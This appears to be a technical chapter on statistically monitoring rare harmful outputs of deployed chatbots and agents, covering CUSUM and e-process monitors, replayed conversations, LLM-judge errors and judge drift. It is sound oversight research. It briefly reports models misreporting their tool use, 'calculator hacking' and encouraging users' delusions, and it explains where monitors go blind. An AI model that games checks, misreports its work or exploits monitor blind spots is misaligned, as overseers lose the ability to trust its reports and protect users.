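*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process to decide whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail. A second model, the verifier, scores each step the agent takes. Using past attempts with known outcomes, the researchers estimate the ratio of how probable the scores so far would be if the attempt were going to fail to how probable they would be if it were going to succeed. Because this estimate is imperfect, Ville's limit may not hold, so they instead set the limit using the highest ratio that each successful past attempt reached.

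On general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failed attempts and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Applying a cutoff to the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failures but wrongly flagged 60% of successes. On maths problems, where the agent failed 43% of the time, stopping flagged attempts early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

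With false-alarm rates like these, the method would be useless for rare harms. If it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless outputs, the developer in the example would have 62,000 false flags a week alongside about ten harmful replies. A much stricter limit needs far more calibration data than the few hundred attempts Sadhuka and colleagues used. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the method wrongly flags fewer than 5 in 100,000 harmless outputs takes about 60,000 harmless examples.

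Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues reported in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026) that a simpler rule works about as well as E-valuator. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a single threshold, set using past outputs with known labels. They compared the two methods on maths answers from two models, one wrong 10% of the time and the other 74%, and on two collections of conversations that included harmful replies. Neither method consistently caught more failures, but the simple threshold caught them earlier. On the maths problems, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through.

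The verifier's quality mattered more than the choice of rule. On one collection of conversations, the monitors caught nearly all harmful replies using a verifier trained for the purpose. On the other, they caught less than 80% using a general-purpose safety model as the verifier.

When judging a single output, a developer can set the threshold using the lowest score reached by each of thousands of finished harmless outputs. That threshold already allows for checking at every step. But the harm rate has only one history, with no end, so its alarm limit has to come from a calculation or a simulation.

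Second, a single score can be strong evidence that a particular answer is harmful, but showing that a rate has doubled requires adding up evidence from hundreds of thousands of outputs. For a rate, the nearest equivalent of Schirmer and colleagues' rule is the fixed weekly limit, which ignores the evidence from earlier weeks.

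## Has the model changed, or only what people ask it?

A change in the traffic mix can raise the harm rate of an unchanged model, as the earlier example of people in personal crisis showed. Suppose 98% of the traffic in the running example is ordinary chat, which produces 1 harmful reply per 100,000, and the other 2% is conversations with people in crisis, which produce 200 per 100,000. Together they give about 5 per 100,000, or the usual 10 events a week. Then more people in distress start using the chatbot, and crisis conversations grow to 4.5% of traffic.

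| Kind of conversation | Harmful replies per 100,000 | Graded replies a week, before | Expected harmful replies, before | Graded replies a week, after | Expected harmful replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 196,000 | 2 | 191,000 | 2 |
| Crisis | 200 | 4,000 | 8 | 9,000 | 18 |
| All | 5 before, 10 after | 200,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 20 |

The overall harm rate has doubled, and the output-by-output CUSUM would signal in about a week, but engineers who search the latest release for a fault will find none.

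### Scoring each case against its own risk

Hospitals have the same problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. Steiner and colleagues designed the risk-adjusted CUSUM to allow for this and tried it on the 6,994 British heart operations mentioned earlier.

The method starts with a risk model, which predicts each patient's chance of death from what doctors know before the operation. The researchers fitted one to the 2,218 operations of 1992 and 1993. The only predictor they needed was the Parsonnet score, a points total that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors:

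ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × score

Their paper misprints the last coefficient as 0.77. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) gives 0.077 for the same data, and only that value reproduces the published risks. A patient with a score of 0 has a 2.5% chance of dying, and a patient with a score of 71, the highest in the group, has an 86% chance.

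The chart then weighs two hypotheses. Either each patient's odds of death, p/(1 − p), are what the risk model predicts, or they are R times higher. Steiner and colleagues set R at 2. They used odds because doubling an 86% probability is impossible, while doubling the odds raises it to 92%. If y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, the weight for patient t is

W_t = y_t · ln R − ln(1 − p_t + R · p_t)

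With R = 2, every operation subtracts ln(1 + p_t) from the chart, and a death adds 0.693. The death of a patient with a score of 0 therefore raises the chart by 0.67, but the death of a patient with a score of 50, whose predicted risk is 54%, raises it by only 0.26. If they survive, the chart falls by 0.024 for the first patient and 0.43 for the second.

Steiner and colleagues ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds, with a limit of 4.5, and another to detect a halving, with a limit of −4. They calculated that these limits give the average of 9,600 patients between false alarms mentioned earlier, but that figure can mislead. When Gombay and colleagues simulated the chart for a doubling, drawing patients from all seven years of records instead of the first two, the average was 6,967 patients and the median was 4,824. A quarter of the false alarms came within 2,063 patients, or about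 two years.

Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, against 6.6% overall, and in March 1995 an unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues. The risk-adjusted chart gave no signal, because the trainees had received easier cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a rise in deaths at the end of 1994, but the signal disappeared after adjustment. The researchers tested how far these results depended on the risk model by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the early data. The trainees' result held up. For the experienced surgeon, some of the less favourable refits took the chart briefly over its limit in 1995.

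One distortion remained because a consultant took over any operation that ran into serious trouble, and the records counted the case as the consultant's. The Parsonnet score can't adjust for this, so trainees will tend to look a little better than predicted and consultants a little worse. A developer that routes difficult conversations from a small model to a larger one will create the same pattern.

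### What the adjustment does when harm is rare

In the running example the risk is never above 0.2%, and for numbers that small ln(1 + p) is practically equal to p. Over a week, the weights therefore add up to

0.693 × (observed events) − (expected events)

or, in units of events, the observed count minus 1.44 times the expected count. That is the weekly CUSUM from before, whose reference value of 14.4 was 1.44 times 10, except that the reference value now moves with the traffic. When crisis conversations reach 4.5%, it rises to 28.7. A count of 20 is well below that, so the chart stays near zero. If the model also became twice as likely to cause harm, the count would be about 40 and the chart would climb.

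A harmful reply adds 0.693 to the score if it came from ordinary chat and 0.691 if it came from a crisis conversation, so the kind of conversation makes almost no difference. In the heart surgery data, by contrast, the scores for a death ranged from 0.67 to below 0.26. For rare harms, the adjustment affects the chart almost entirely through the expected count. The developer can therefore get practically the same chart without a risk estimate for each reply, by multiplying the harm rate for each of a few kinds of request by the number of graded replies of that kind.

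A combined chart can be slow to detect a rise in only one kind of request. Suppose harmful replies in ordinary chat rise fivefold, from 2 a week to 10, and the crisis rate stays the same. The total is 18 against a reference value of 14.4, so the combined chart climbs slowly. A chart for ordinary chat alone would have 10 events against a reference value of 2.8 and would signal much sooner. The combined chart works best when a change multiplies the risk of every kind of request by the same factor, as the odds-ratio hypothesis assumes.

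The expected count is also uncertain because the rates used to calculate it are estimates. After ten steady weeks, the developer has about 80 crisis events and 20 ordinary ones, so the two rates have relative standard errors of 11% and 22%. Splitting the traffic into more kinds removes more of the mix effect but leaves fewer events to estimate each rate.

The alarm limit also needs adjusting, because false alarms depend on how many events the chart has counted. A limit of 4.88 gives one false alarm a year at 10 expected events a week, but one every six months at 20. Raising the limit by about 0.7 restores the rate of one a year.

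A developer should also keep the unadjusted chart, since a rise caused by a change in the traffic mix still means more people are harmed. If only the unadjusted chart signals, the developer should look at who is now using the product and whether it serves them safely. If both charts signal, the more likely cause is the model, its instructions or the judge.

### How well adjusted charts have performed

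Many surgical units use an older display, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths. Like Wald's running sum, that total can drift far from its alarm limit during a run of good results. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this building up credit. They compared VLAD with CUSUM in four simulated scenarios, with 10,000 CUSUM charts in each.

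In one scenario the death rate was 10% throughout, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. By patient 100, every CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the VLADs. The CUSUMs were certain to be over, because six deaths at this risk add 3.59 to the chart and the limit was 3.4. In another scenario, the death rate was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%. After 200 patients, 32% of the CUSUMs and 21% of the VLADs were over the limit, although more VLADs than CUSUMs had been over it at 25 and 50 patients. When nothing had changed, about 3% of the charts of each type were over the limit at patient 200.

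All the simulated patients within a scenario had the same expected risk, so the comparison is evidence for restarting the sum at zero, not for risk adjustment. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the VLAD, which is easier to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to raise the alarms.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined the two in one chart and tried it on 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. When the CUSUM signals, the chart colours the stretch since the CUSUM last stood at zero and reports how many more adverse events occurred than expected. They call these excess events potentially avoidable. The count helps describe the size of a problem, but it is biased upwards because the chart selects the stretch for its bad results. In the running example, a limit of 4.88 equals about seven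 events, so every alarm, including every false one, would report at least seven "avoidable" harmful replies.

The most thorough trial against an outside standard comes from Massachusetts, which publishes yearly death rates for coronary bypass surgery. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to 23,020 admissions from 2002 to 2007. They set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death and restarted it every year to match the state's reports. The state had flagged two hospitals, one of them four years running, for a total of 5 flagged hospital-years out of 83. The automated test found all five and raised one false alarm. (The paper reports 79 correct results out of 80 unflagged hospital-years, but 83 minus 5 leaves 78.) The state published its first finding on the worst hospital at least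 two years after collecting the data. A test that checks each case as it arrives could have warned the hospital within the year.

This result is encouraging for small counts, since a hospital in the study typically had only about four to eight expected deaths a year. But four of the five successes came from one hospital. The state's own method used the same patients and risk factors as the test, so a missing factor would have skewed both in the same way. State staff had also checked every death by hand, and Matheny and colleagues acknowledge that a live system would have to work with less reliable data.

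### Splitting traffic between two models

A developer can randomly assign users to the old or new model during the same weeks and have the same judge grade both groups' outputs. Apart from chance, the two groups then have the same mix of topics, languages and moods. Any difference too large to be sampling noise must come from the model or from what the model leads people to do.

Suppose the developer in the example normally grades one reply in fifty, which means the service produces 10 million replies a week. If 1% of users get the new model, it produces 100,000 replies a week, and the developer can grade all of them along with 100,000 from the old model. At the baseline rate, each group includes about five harmful replies a week. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 18 baseline events per group, as calculated earlier for an estimated baseline, so the comparison needs about three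 and a half weeks. During that time, 99% of users stay on the old model.

The developer should assign each user, rather than each reply, to the old or new model, because a reply depends on what the model has already written in the conversation. The developer can also keep a small group of users on the old model after the full release. If the harm rate later rises in both groups, the new model is probably not the cause.

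### Replaying old conversations

A developer can also hold the requests fixed and change only the model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes a test in which OpenAI continued internal coding sessions from the same point with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then graded the final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. At level 3, the rate was 0.01% for both models.

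A new model's rate on replayed conversations should be compared with the old model's rate on replayed conversations, not its rate in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's rates on replayed ChatGPT conversations sometimes differed markedly from its rates in real use, so comparing GPT-5.5's replayed rate with GPT-5.4's real one would mix that discrepancy with the difference between the models. Comparing two replayed rates removes the bias only if it affects both models equally. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations makes some replies look like fabricated facts, and that this may affect the two models to different degrees.

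#### Forecasting a release

Deployment simulation uses the same idea to predict a model's harm rates before release. Williams and colleagues drew random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of harmful replies is the forecast. After the release, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the result with the forecast.

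OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by the median error would be 15 or 6.7. For rare harms, sampling noise explains part of this error. Half of the time, two counts that each average 10 will differ by more than about a third, even if the underlying rates are identical. Still, a method with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 can't settle whether a rate has risen by half, and it gives only moderate evidence of a doubling.

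The simulation also struggles to beat the simple forecast that a new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It did better where behaviour changed a lot, beating the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. It anticipated that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use far more often than GPT-5.2, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 against an actual 207, up from 65. For fabricated facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

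#### Splitting the error

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the replay differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two once GPT-5.4 was in use:

- To measure the effect of imperfect replay, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again and compared the result with its real rate.
- To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2-era conversations with its replies to conversations from its own deployment, all of them replayed.

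Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including a forecast for "calculator hacking" that was 21 times too low. The researchers suspect their replay generated text through a different pipeline from the live service, a fault they have since corrected. With perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The 2.5 figure comes from comparing one model with itself on two sets of conversations from successive deployments, so it estimates how far a change in what people ask can move a rate by itself. In at least one of the 20 categories, the shift was big enough to produce a false doubling or hide a real one, although sampling noise could account for some of it. The two kinds of error can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either was small.

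Older conversations make forecasts less accurate. When the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Replay is hardest for agents, which edit files, run programs and search the web as they work. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, and the systems have changed since the original session. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses. When a third model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it was guessing. OpenAI has continued to use the method on agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*,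 a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Rates that move while the model stays put

Williams and colleagues measured drift within single deployments that was often larger than the change between successive models. This is a serious problem for a developer who compares the month before a release with the month after. But some of that drift must be noise, because at GPT-5.2's sample size, a harm at 5 per 100,000 would have appeared only a few times a week.

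The researchers drew their conversations from a long period, hoping to even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### How the adjustment can fail

A risk model can allow only for the risks it includes. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how hard a patient's arteries are to operate on. Steiner and colleagues explain that this was deliberate, because both depend on the surgeon's judgement. A surgeon who overstates these risks, knowingly or not, will seem to do better than predicted. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind every alarm, and that the hospital add to the model any new risk factor this reveals.

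A chatbot developer's own classifier decides which conversations count as crises, so a classifier error can hide a real rise in harm without anyone cheating. If an update wrongly labels 1% of ordinary conversations as crises, and the developer keeps the harm rates estimated before the update, the developer's expected count rises from 10 to about 13.9 a week, and the reference value from 14.4 to 20. If the model's harm rate then doubles, the actual count rises to 20. That only matches the reference value, so the chart has no tendency to climb and the alarm may take months. A developer can guard against this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample before switching, and by having people outside the product team check the labels.

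Refitting the risk model on recent data can hide a slow rise, just as re-estimating a baseline can. Matheny and colleagues refitted theirs every month on the previous 11 months. That was fairly safe because they pooled data from 13 or 14 hospitals, so a decline at one had a limited effect on the average. A developer with one model has no such pool. Steiner and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the risks from a fixed early period. A developer can do the same, or replay this month's conversations with an archived copy of the old model.

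The model can also influence the risk score. Surgeons' scores use only what doctors know before the operation, but in a long conversation, the text before the latest reply includes the model's own earlier replies. If a model encourages a user's delusions for an hour, an ordinary conversation can become a crisis conversation. A score based on the whole conversation would then raise the expected count and hide the model's role in the harm. Scoring only the user's first message avoids this, but misses crises that users reveal later. Deployment simulation has a similar gap, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the new one writes only the last. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

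Finally, a model can change who uses it. In the opening example, crisis conversations might have grown from 2% to 4.5% because a new version was better company and people in distress kept coming back. The adjusted chart would still show no change, even though the release caused the whole rise. A randomised split can reveal this if the developer compares the two groups' traffic as well as their harm rates, since crisis conversations would grow mainly among users of the new model. The split works less well for people who sign up because they have heard what the new model will do, since they may be assigned to either group. To detect them, the developer has to compare new accounts' requests before and after the release, but the season or the news could also cause any difference.

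## How can a rate be tracked when nobody has labelled the outputs?

Every chart so far relies on the judge's labels being correct, but an LLM judge makes mistakes, and having people label all 200,000 replies a week would cost too much. These mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

### When most flags are wrong

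Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (its recall) and 50 of every 100,000 harmless ones (its false positive rate). If 5 in 100,000 replies are harmful, this judge labels 99.95% of replies correctly. Out of every 100,000 replies, it flags 4.5 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones, or 54.5 in all. If the harm rate doubles, it flags 59. At 200,000 replies a week, the number of flags rises from 109 to 118, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

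The table applies the square-root formula for a known baseline (80% power, 5% chance of a false alarm) to judges with 90% recall and different false positive rates. With a perfect judge, detecting the rise would take 0.9 weeks.

| False positives per 100,000 harmless replies | Flags per 100,000 at the baseline | Flags per 100,000 after a doubling | Weeks of grading to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
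| 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 59 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 504.5 | 509 | 78 |
| 3,000 | 3,004.5 | 3,009 | 460 |

The last row corresponds to the best result in *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tested 20 language models as safety judges on conversations with companion chatbots. Their false positive rates ran from 3% to 90%. Companion chats are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic, but even the lowest of these rates would have to fall sixtyfold to reach 50 per 100,000.

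The false positive rate also depends on what the harmless outputs look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured a detector that ranks a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A larger share of these borderline sessions would raise the number of flags even if the model, the judge and the true harm rate stayed the same. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 5 attacks per 100,000 sessions, the same error rates would give about one true alert in 5,000.

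In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared detecting these messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases. OpenAI's post gives no recall or false positive rate for its detectors, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.01% is false positives. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

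### Subtracting the false flags

Medical screening has the same difficulty, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for it in 1978. Let θ be the true harm rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of outputs that the judge flags, m, is then

m = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f)/(r − f)

In the example, this is (54.5 − 50)/0.8995, which recovers the true rate of 5 per 100,000. The formula fails when r equals f, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, because the judge is then as likely to flag a harmless output as a harmful one.

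In practice, the developer has to estimate m, r and f, and each estimate has its own error. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[Var(m) + θ² · Var(r) + (1 − θ)² · Var(f)] / (r − f)²

For a rare harm, θ² is tiny, so errors in measuring recall hardly matter. Measuring recall on 100 known harmful replies adds a standard error of less than 0.2 per 100,000, but measuring the false positive rate on 10,000 replies that people have confirmed as harmless adds about 25 per 100,000, five times the baseline. Reducing that to 1 per 100,000 takes about 6 million confirmed harmless replies, or 31 weeks of the developer's whole sample. People could estimate the harm rate with the same precision by labelling a random sample of 500,000 replies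 without using the judge.

Surveys of COVID-19 antibodies ran into this problem in 2020. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reviews a survey in Santa Clara County, California, that used a test with a false positive rate of about 0.5% (plausibly 0.2% to 1.2%). After correcting for test errors, the researchers estimated that 1.2% or 2.8% of people had antibodies, depending on whether they weighted the sample to match the population. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. The false positive rate in that survey was about half the rate the researchers were trying to measure, whereas in the running example it is ten times the harm rate.

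Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) add in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the formula often gives negative rates, and that analysts who use it treat the test's error rates as known when they are only estimates. If the developer believes the false positive rate is 55 per 100,000 when it is really 50, the corrected harm rate is negative.

A developer who only wants to detect a rise doesn't need the correction. The chart compares the flagged rate with its own past, and a false positive rate that stays at 50 per 100,000 adds the same amount every week. The extra flags make the chart slower to detect a rise but don't bias it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether a failure rate is below a limit, adjusting the limit instead of correcting the estimate. For a harm limit of 10 per 100,000, the developer would compare the flagged rate with 59.

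#### Reading only the flags

People can also remove the false positives by reading only the flagged replies, since nearly all the others are harmless. In the example, they would read 109 replies a week, about 9 of them harmful. If the harm rate doubles, about 18 will be harmful, and the developer can detect the rise in about a week of grading. With a false positive rate of 3%, people would have to read about 6,000 flagged replies a week, which is a lot of work but only 3% of the sample.

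The readers will also make mistakes. Clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

This method can't recover the harmful replies that the judge misses. If an update cut the judge's recall from 90% to 45% just as the harm rate doubled, the number of confirmed harmful replies would stay the same. Rerunning the judge regularly on a fixed set of 100 known harmful replies would reveal such a large drop. If that set contained only replies that the judge had found, it would leave out the kinds of harm that the judge always misses.

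### When the judge flags nothing

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing. The numerator is then 0 − f, so the estimated harm rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations. The conversations came from an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and its automatic quality gate passed all of them. A human reviewer read the same conversations and confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as an order the agent failed to place after the customer confirmed it.

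In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described faults in the cart or in order confirmation. The judge's scoring scheme had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of those 114 faults under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule.

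The zero is therefore mainly evidence of a badly connected system and doesn't show that language models can't recognise these defects. Recall could be higher on real customers' conversations, because Zhang and colleagues generated theirs artificially and included an unusually large share of the difficult kinds. The human count may be too low, since a single analyst reviewed that batch. In a separate check, two reviewers read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

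A developer can test for a disconnected gate by planting a few known harmful replies in the weekly sample and checking that they reach the final count.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing site Pinterest has run a system for measuring rare violations every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues, who built it, measure the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy. Uniform sampling would spend most of the labelling budget on harmless images, so they use the risk scores that Pinterest's existing safety models already give each item. The system works in four steps:

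1. It gives each item a weight, w = C · (s + ε), where C is the number of views that day and s is the risk score. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. It draws a sample in which each item's chance of selection, p, is proportional to its weight. To do this in one pass through the log, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −ln(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. The daily sample is between 10,000 and 100,000 items, depending on the policy.
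3. A language model labels each sampled item, following a description of the policy that experts have reviewed.
4. It estimates the violation rate as Σ(C · Y/p) / Σ(C/p), where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

The last step corrects for the uneven sampling. With these weights, C/p is almost proportional to 1/s, so an item with a risk score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. The risk score affects which items get labelled but does not bias the result. In a simulation, severely degrading the score widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%.

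In production, weighting by risk gave 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. In the simulation, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominated the estimate.

A chatbot developer could use Pinterest's method by running a classifier that needs little compute over all traffic and treating each reply as one view. Every reply could still enter the sample, so the estimate would cover all of them. This is an advantage over the screen that Sharma and colleagues used, which permanently excluded some conversations, including all those in which users showed malicious intent.

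Weighted sampling reduces random error but not the bias from the labelling model's mistakes. If the labelling model wrongly flags 50 harmless items per 100,000, they still add 50 per 100,000 to the reweighted rate. A false flag on a low-scoring item also gets a very large weight.

#### When Pinterest corrects its numbers

Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people relabel a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically tests the model on fresh examples labelled by experts. People check items drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, because error rates measured on a convenient set may not apply to the content users see.

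Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, because the correction adds noise of its own. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula in two situations:

- The estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.
- The gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change that the system should detect.

In the running example, false positives make up 92% of the flagged rate, so under this rule the developer would always apply the correction. They could skip it only if the false positive rate were below about 0.5 per 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take 600,000 harmless replies with no false flags.

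Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential but reports that it can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Given its sample sizes and the gain from weighting, the rates must be at least roughly 50 per 100,000 for one policy and 850 for another, which are 10 and 170 times the baseline in the running example. Pinterest's results are therefore good evidence for weighted sampling, but only at rates where false positives matter less.

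Dobi and colleagues also report that, for many policies, inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Labelling more items would not fix the inconsistency or the topic shifts. They found that most false positives were borderline content, so a rise in false flags may still mean users are seeing worse material. More flags on a chatbot's nearly harmful replies may likewise be worth investigating, even if the strict harm rate is unchanged.

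### When the judge changes

A small change in the judge can look like a rise in harm. In the example, an update that raises the false positive rate from 50 to 54.5 per 100,000 would make harmful outputs appear to double. Differences between real judges can be far larger. When Pinterest gave three leading models the same task on an expert-labelled set for one policy, their false positive rates differed by up to 4.3 percentage points and their recall by up to 15.7. Expert-labelled sets often contain many difficult cases, so the gap on ordinary content may be smaller.

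*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell changes in the judge from changes in the product. The developer sets aside a fixed set of outputs with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them after every few live items. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. One of the betting tests described earlier checks for a fall in quality in the live scores, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. If the anchor test signals first, or within a set number of items after the live test, the method attributes the change to the judge.

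In the experiments, a newer model silently replaced the original judge and scored slightly more generously. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the product, but this is weak evidence because the live test signals only when scores fall. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowers scores. With a margin of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

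Li also tried the common practice of rerunning an ordinary significance test on a rolling window after every new score, which gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Too few anchors caused a different failure. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs where an artificial shift had affected only the judge.

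All these tests used quality scores, which give some information about every item, whereas yes-or-no harm labels give much less. If the false positive rate rises by 4.5 per 100,000, the chance of a new false flag among 200 harmless anchors is less than 1%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 67,000 anchors. Borderline anchors would probably reveal changes sooner, because a judge's labels are most likely to change on them.

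When the developer controls the update, it is simpler to run the old and new judges on the same week's 200,000 replies and have people read only the replies on which the judges disagree. In the example, the new judge would produce about nine extra false flags. If another company runs the judge, the developer needs a pinned version, which the provider promises not to alter.

Human checks on a judge can also be small and frequent. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 outputs a week, including some that the judge rejected. The team compares the judge and each human rater with the raters' majority vote, so the standard for the judge reflects how much people disagree. If the judge has drifted, the team rewrites the judge's instructions and reviews them by hand before using them. When a judge is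 used to track a harm rate, new instructions can themselves make the measured rate jump, so the developer should also use them to relabel outputs from some earlier weeks.

### Working with few labels or none

Some methods combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Prediction-powered inference starts with the rate at which an automatic judge flags outputs in a large sample, then subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeds the human rate on a small sample labelled by both. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also studied a version that multiplies the judge's contribution by a tuning factor.

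The gain from adding judge labels nearly disappears when harm is rare. By the method's formulas, the untuned version in the running example has about ten times the variance of counting the harmful replies in the human-labelled sample, because the judge's false flags add noise. The best tuning factor is about 0.08, and even with unlimited judge labels it reduces the variance by only 7% compared with counting. The judge is far more useful for choosing which replies people should read.

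In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using human labels to set limits on those error rates. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. But 1,000 human-labelled replies at the baseline rate would probably include no harmful ones. The method would then start with a recall range of about 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the example judge's true recall of 90%.

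#### Monitoring with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies prediction-powered inference to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The limit on false alarms holds even if the labelling model is poor, but the method needs at least one true label at every step.

In the main test on a language model, each step had one answer labelled by a human and 15 labelled by another model. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

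Errors were common in this test, but if only 5 in 100,000 replies were harmful, a person labelling one reply per step would find a harmful one about once every 20,000 steps.

#### Monitoring without new labels

The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) needs human labels only before deployment. It trains a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input, and uses the labelled data to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, it tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cutoff, subtracts the false positives measured before deployment, and raises an alarm if the remaining share rises too far.

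Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of inputs wrongly placed above the cutoff does not grow after deployment. For a harm monitor, this means the judge's false positives must not increase, which a developer cannot take for granted. The assumption held in about half of their tests. When it failed, the share often grew by less than one percentage point, which the researchers considered small. But one percentage point is 1,000 per 100,000, or 200 times the baseline in the running example.

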